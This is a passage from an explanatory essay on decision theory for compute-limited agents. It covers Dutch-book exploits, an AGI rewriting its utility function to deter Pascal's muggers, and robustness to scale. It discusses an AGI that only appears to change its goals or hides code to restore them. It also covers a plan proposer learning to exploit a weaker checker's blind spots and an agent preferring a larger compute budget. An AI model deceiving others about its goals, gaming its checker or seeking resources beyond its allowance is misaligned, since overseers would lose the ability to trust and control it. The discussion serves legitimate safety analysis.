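If an agent prefers one option at a small budget and another at a larger one, someone might make money by trading with it before and after its budget grows. Suppose the agent owns a free ticket for the good gamble's prize, which is worth 1,000 utils in expectation. With 1,000 draws, the agent almost always values the ticket at zero, so it sells the ticket for 1 util. After an upgrade to 10 million draws, it buys the ticket back for 300 utils, leaving it with the same ticket and 299 fewer utils. The scheme works about 99 percent of the time.

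A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and many philosophers take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument assumes a bookie who knows no more than the agent, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed bookie. Here the buyer knows what the ticket is worth and the agent doesn't. The agent's mistake is like selling a painting before learning who painted it.

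Selling the ticket would be harder to justify if the agent knew what its larger sample was likely to show. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* defends the principle that if you would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer A now. It also describes a better-informed friend whose advice you can already predict. The agent's later self is almost such a friend. With 10 million draws, it would want more than 1 util for the ticket unless none of the draws won, which has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. An agent that knows this should keep the ticket.

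An agent that always uses 1,000 fresh draws is much easier to exploit. A trader can repeatedly offer it the ticket for 900,000 utils. About once in a thousand offers, the agent draws a win, values the ticket at a million utils and buys it. The next time it draws no win, it sells the ticket back for 1 util. The trader can repeat this forever without knowing anything the agent doesn't. An agent that kept its old draws and added to them would soon stop losing utils this way, but the fixed-n agent can't do that without using more than n draws.

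This trick fails against DanielLC's version, which always gives the same answer about a single ticket, but a trader can still exploit it by bundling tickets. Suppose the agent owns 10,000 tickets with independent draws. Each ticket alone looks worthless to the agent, so it sells them one at a time for 1 util each. The trader then offers the whole set back for a million utils. The chance that at least one ticket wins is about 1 percent, so a typical sample of 1,000 worlds contains about ten with a winning ticket, and the set looks worth about 10 million utils. The agent buys the set back and ends up 990,000 utils poorer.

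This is a true Dutch book, and it also makes the fixed-n rule unstable. When an agent chooses a successor, it chooses how to make many future decisions at once. An agent that expects more than about 700 independent good gambles would refuse each one if it were offered separately, but would typically approve a successor that accepts them all. The problem doesn't arise if every offer depends on the same fact, such as whether people from outside our universe have magic powers, because then a thousand offers are no more likely to include a win than a single offer.

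An agent could avoid the conflict by choosing a policy for its whole life at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. They find the theorem unsatisfying because no powerful agent could make all its decisions in one computation.

The losses from repeated reversals add up. The agent that works through the Pasadena game term by term, with a sure 0.7 utils as the alternative, changes its mind at each of the early steps. If it starts with the sure sum and a trader charges 0.1 utils per exchange, it will pay four times and end up with the sure sum again, 0.4 utils poorer. It stops paying there because its estimates are getting closer together. In general, an agent whose estimates converge will pay a fixed fee only finitely many times. An agent that keeps adding random Pasadena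 draws to its sample never stops changing its mind, so it will keep paying forever.

Demski and colleagues suggest a less strict standard for agents with limited computing power, based on an approach called logical induction. A trader should not be able to exploit the agent's beliefs easily, where ease depends on how complicated the trader's strategy is and how much computation it takes. This standard might allow the agent to sell the ticket before the upgrade, but it would not allow the agent to pay to swap back and forth on every odd and even step.

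### Changing the utility function to deter muggers

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an agent that keeps its decision rule but changes what it wants. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) In the paper's example, someone tells a paperclip-maximising AGI that they control the universe and will eradicate paperclips unless it hands over a small amount of resources. Even if the AGI assigns this claim a probability of only 10⁻¹², it will comply. It might therefore want a new utility function under which giving in to such threats is never worthwhile.

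An agent normally has a strong reason to leave its goals alone, because it judges any change by its current goals. An agent that wants paperclips, for instance, will probably make fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent may change its goals anyway: it expects to do better by its *old* utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. For example, muggers have no reason to threaten an agent if they can see that it will never pay.

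The AGI decides whether to make itself immune to threats using the same arithmetic that made it a target. Suppose a threat has a 10⁻¹² probability of being genuine and would destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips. Ignoring it loses 1,000 paperclips in expectation, while paying loses 5. Immunity saves those 5 if it keeps the mugger away, but it loses more than it saves if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that a mugger with real powers will make the threat anyway and carry it out. If the threat is a million times larger, that chance must be below 1 in 200 million for immunity to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky's mugger could therefore use the same reasoning to persuade the AGI to pay or to remain vulnerable.

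Deterrence also gives the AGI no reason to become immune to Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. By the AGI's current standard, his offer is worth 100 times what he asks for, so it wouldn't want to drive him away. If its reputation for paying attracted a thousand times as many con artists, the offer would be worth only 0.1 utils, a tenth of what he asks for, and the AGI would refuse without changing its goals.

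Miller and colleagues raise several difficulties themselves. Blackmail is hard to define. A negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a latte without payment does not. The AGI may also still want to bribe some of its enemies. Other agents have reason to doubt that the change is permanent, because the AGI would do better by its old goals if it only appeared to change, or if it hid a virus in its code that later restored the old utility function. It may then have to use resources to search itself for such a virus. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change, because it doesn't need to worry about how others treat it.

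An agent with a small budget may also lack the skill to do this safely. *preference stability* notes that less advanced agents might not understand what effects changes to themselves would have, so they could damage goals they wanted to preserve.

Another approach, the updateless decision theory that Demski and colleagues study, might make the change unnecessary. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. If a known policy of refusal would keep muggers away, the agent would refuse. It would still have to estimate how many genuine magicians the policy would fail to deter.

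### Robustness to scale

Alignment researchers use the term "robustness to scale" for a design's ability to keep working as its capabilities change, and they distinguish three kinds. A design that is robust to scaling up doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One that is robust to scaling down doesn't need the AI to be extremely capable, or at least fails gracefully when it isn't. One that is robust to relative scale doesn't need its parts to be about equally powerful.

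Finite sampling fails when scaled up, because it stops protecting the agent from a mugger once the agent can take enough draws. Exact expected utility has trouble when scaled down, because an approximation with 1,000 draws usually misses a one-in-a-million disaster. Relative scale matters when one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them. If the proposer takes 10 million draws and the checker takes 1,000, the checker will miss a one-in-a-million flaw 99.9 percent of the time, and the proposer may learn to favour plans with such flaws.

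Nobody has a method that works even with unlimited computing power, so scaling down is more useful as a test of arguments than as a practical worry. For example, people sometimes argue that being able to read everything an AI is thinking would be enough to make it safe. That may be true if the reading is perfect, but a merely good version could miss the one thought that matters. The same test applies to limit theorems. A proof that an agent chooses correctly as its budget grows without end doesn't show that it will choose correctly on a real machine, where it might have 10 million draws and need 10 billion.

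Some researchers doubt that robustness to scaling down or to relative scale matters so much. If engineers can confirm by measurement that a component's ability is well above the level at which the system would fail, they don't need a design that also works below that level. They may also be able to keep the parts of a system close in power by improving them in small steps. Others reply that when the parts have different jobs, one can improve much faster than another.

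A computing budget is unusually easy to measure, which supports the doubters' case. An engineer who wants a 99 percent chance that an agent notices a one-in-a-million disaster can calculate that the agent needs 4.6 million draws, and check that it has them. The engineer can't do this for a disaster whose probability nobody knows. The concern about scaling up is harder to dismiss, because measuring the budget today doesn't stop the agent from getting a faster computer later. A designer who depends on a small budget has to keep control of the hardware and expect an agent trying to maximise expected utility to prefer a larger budget.
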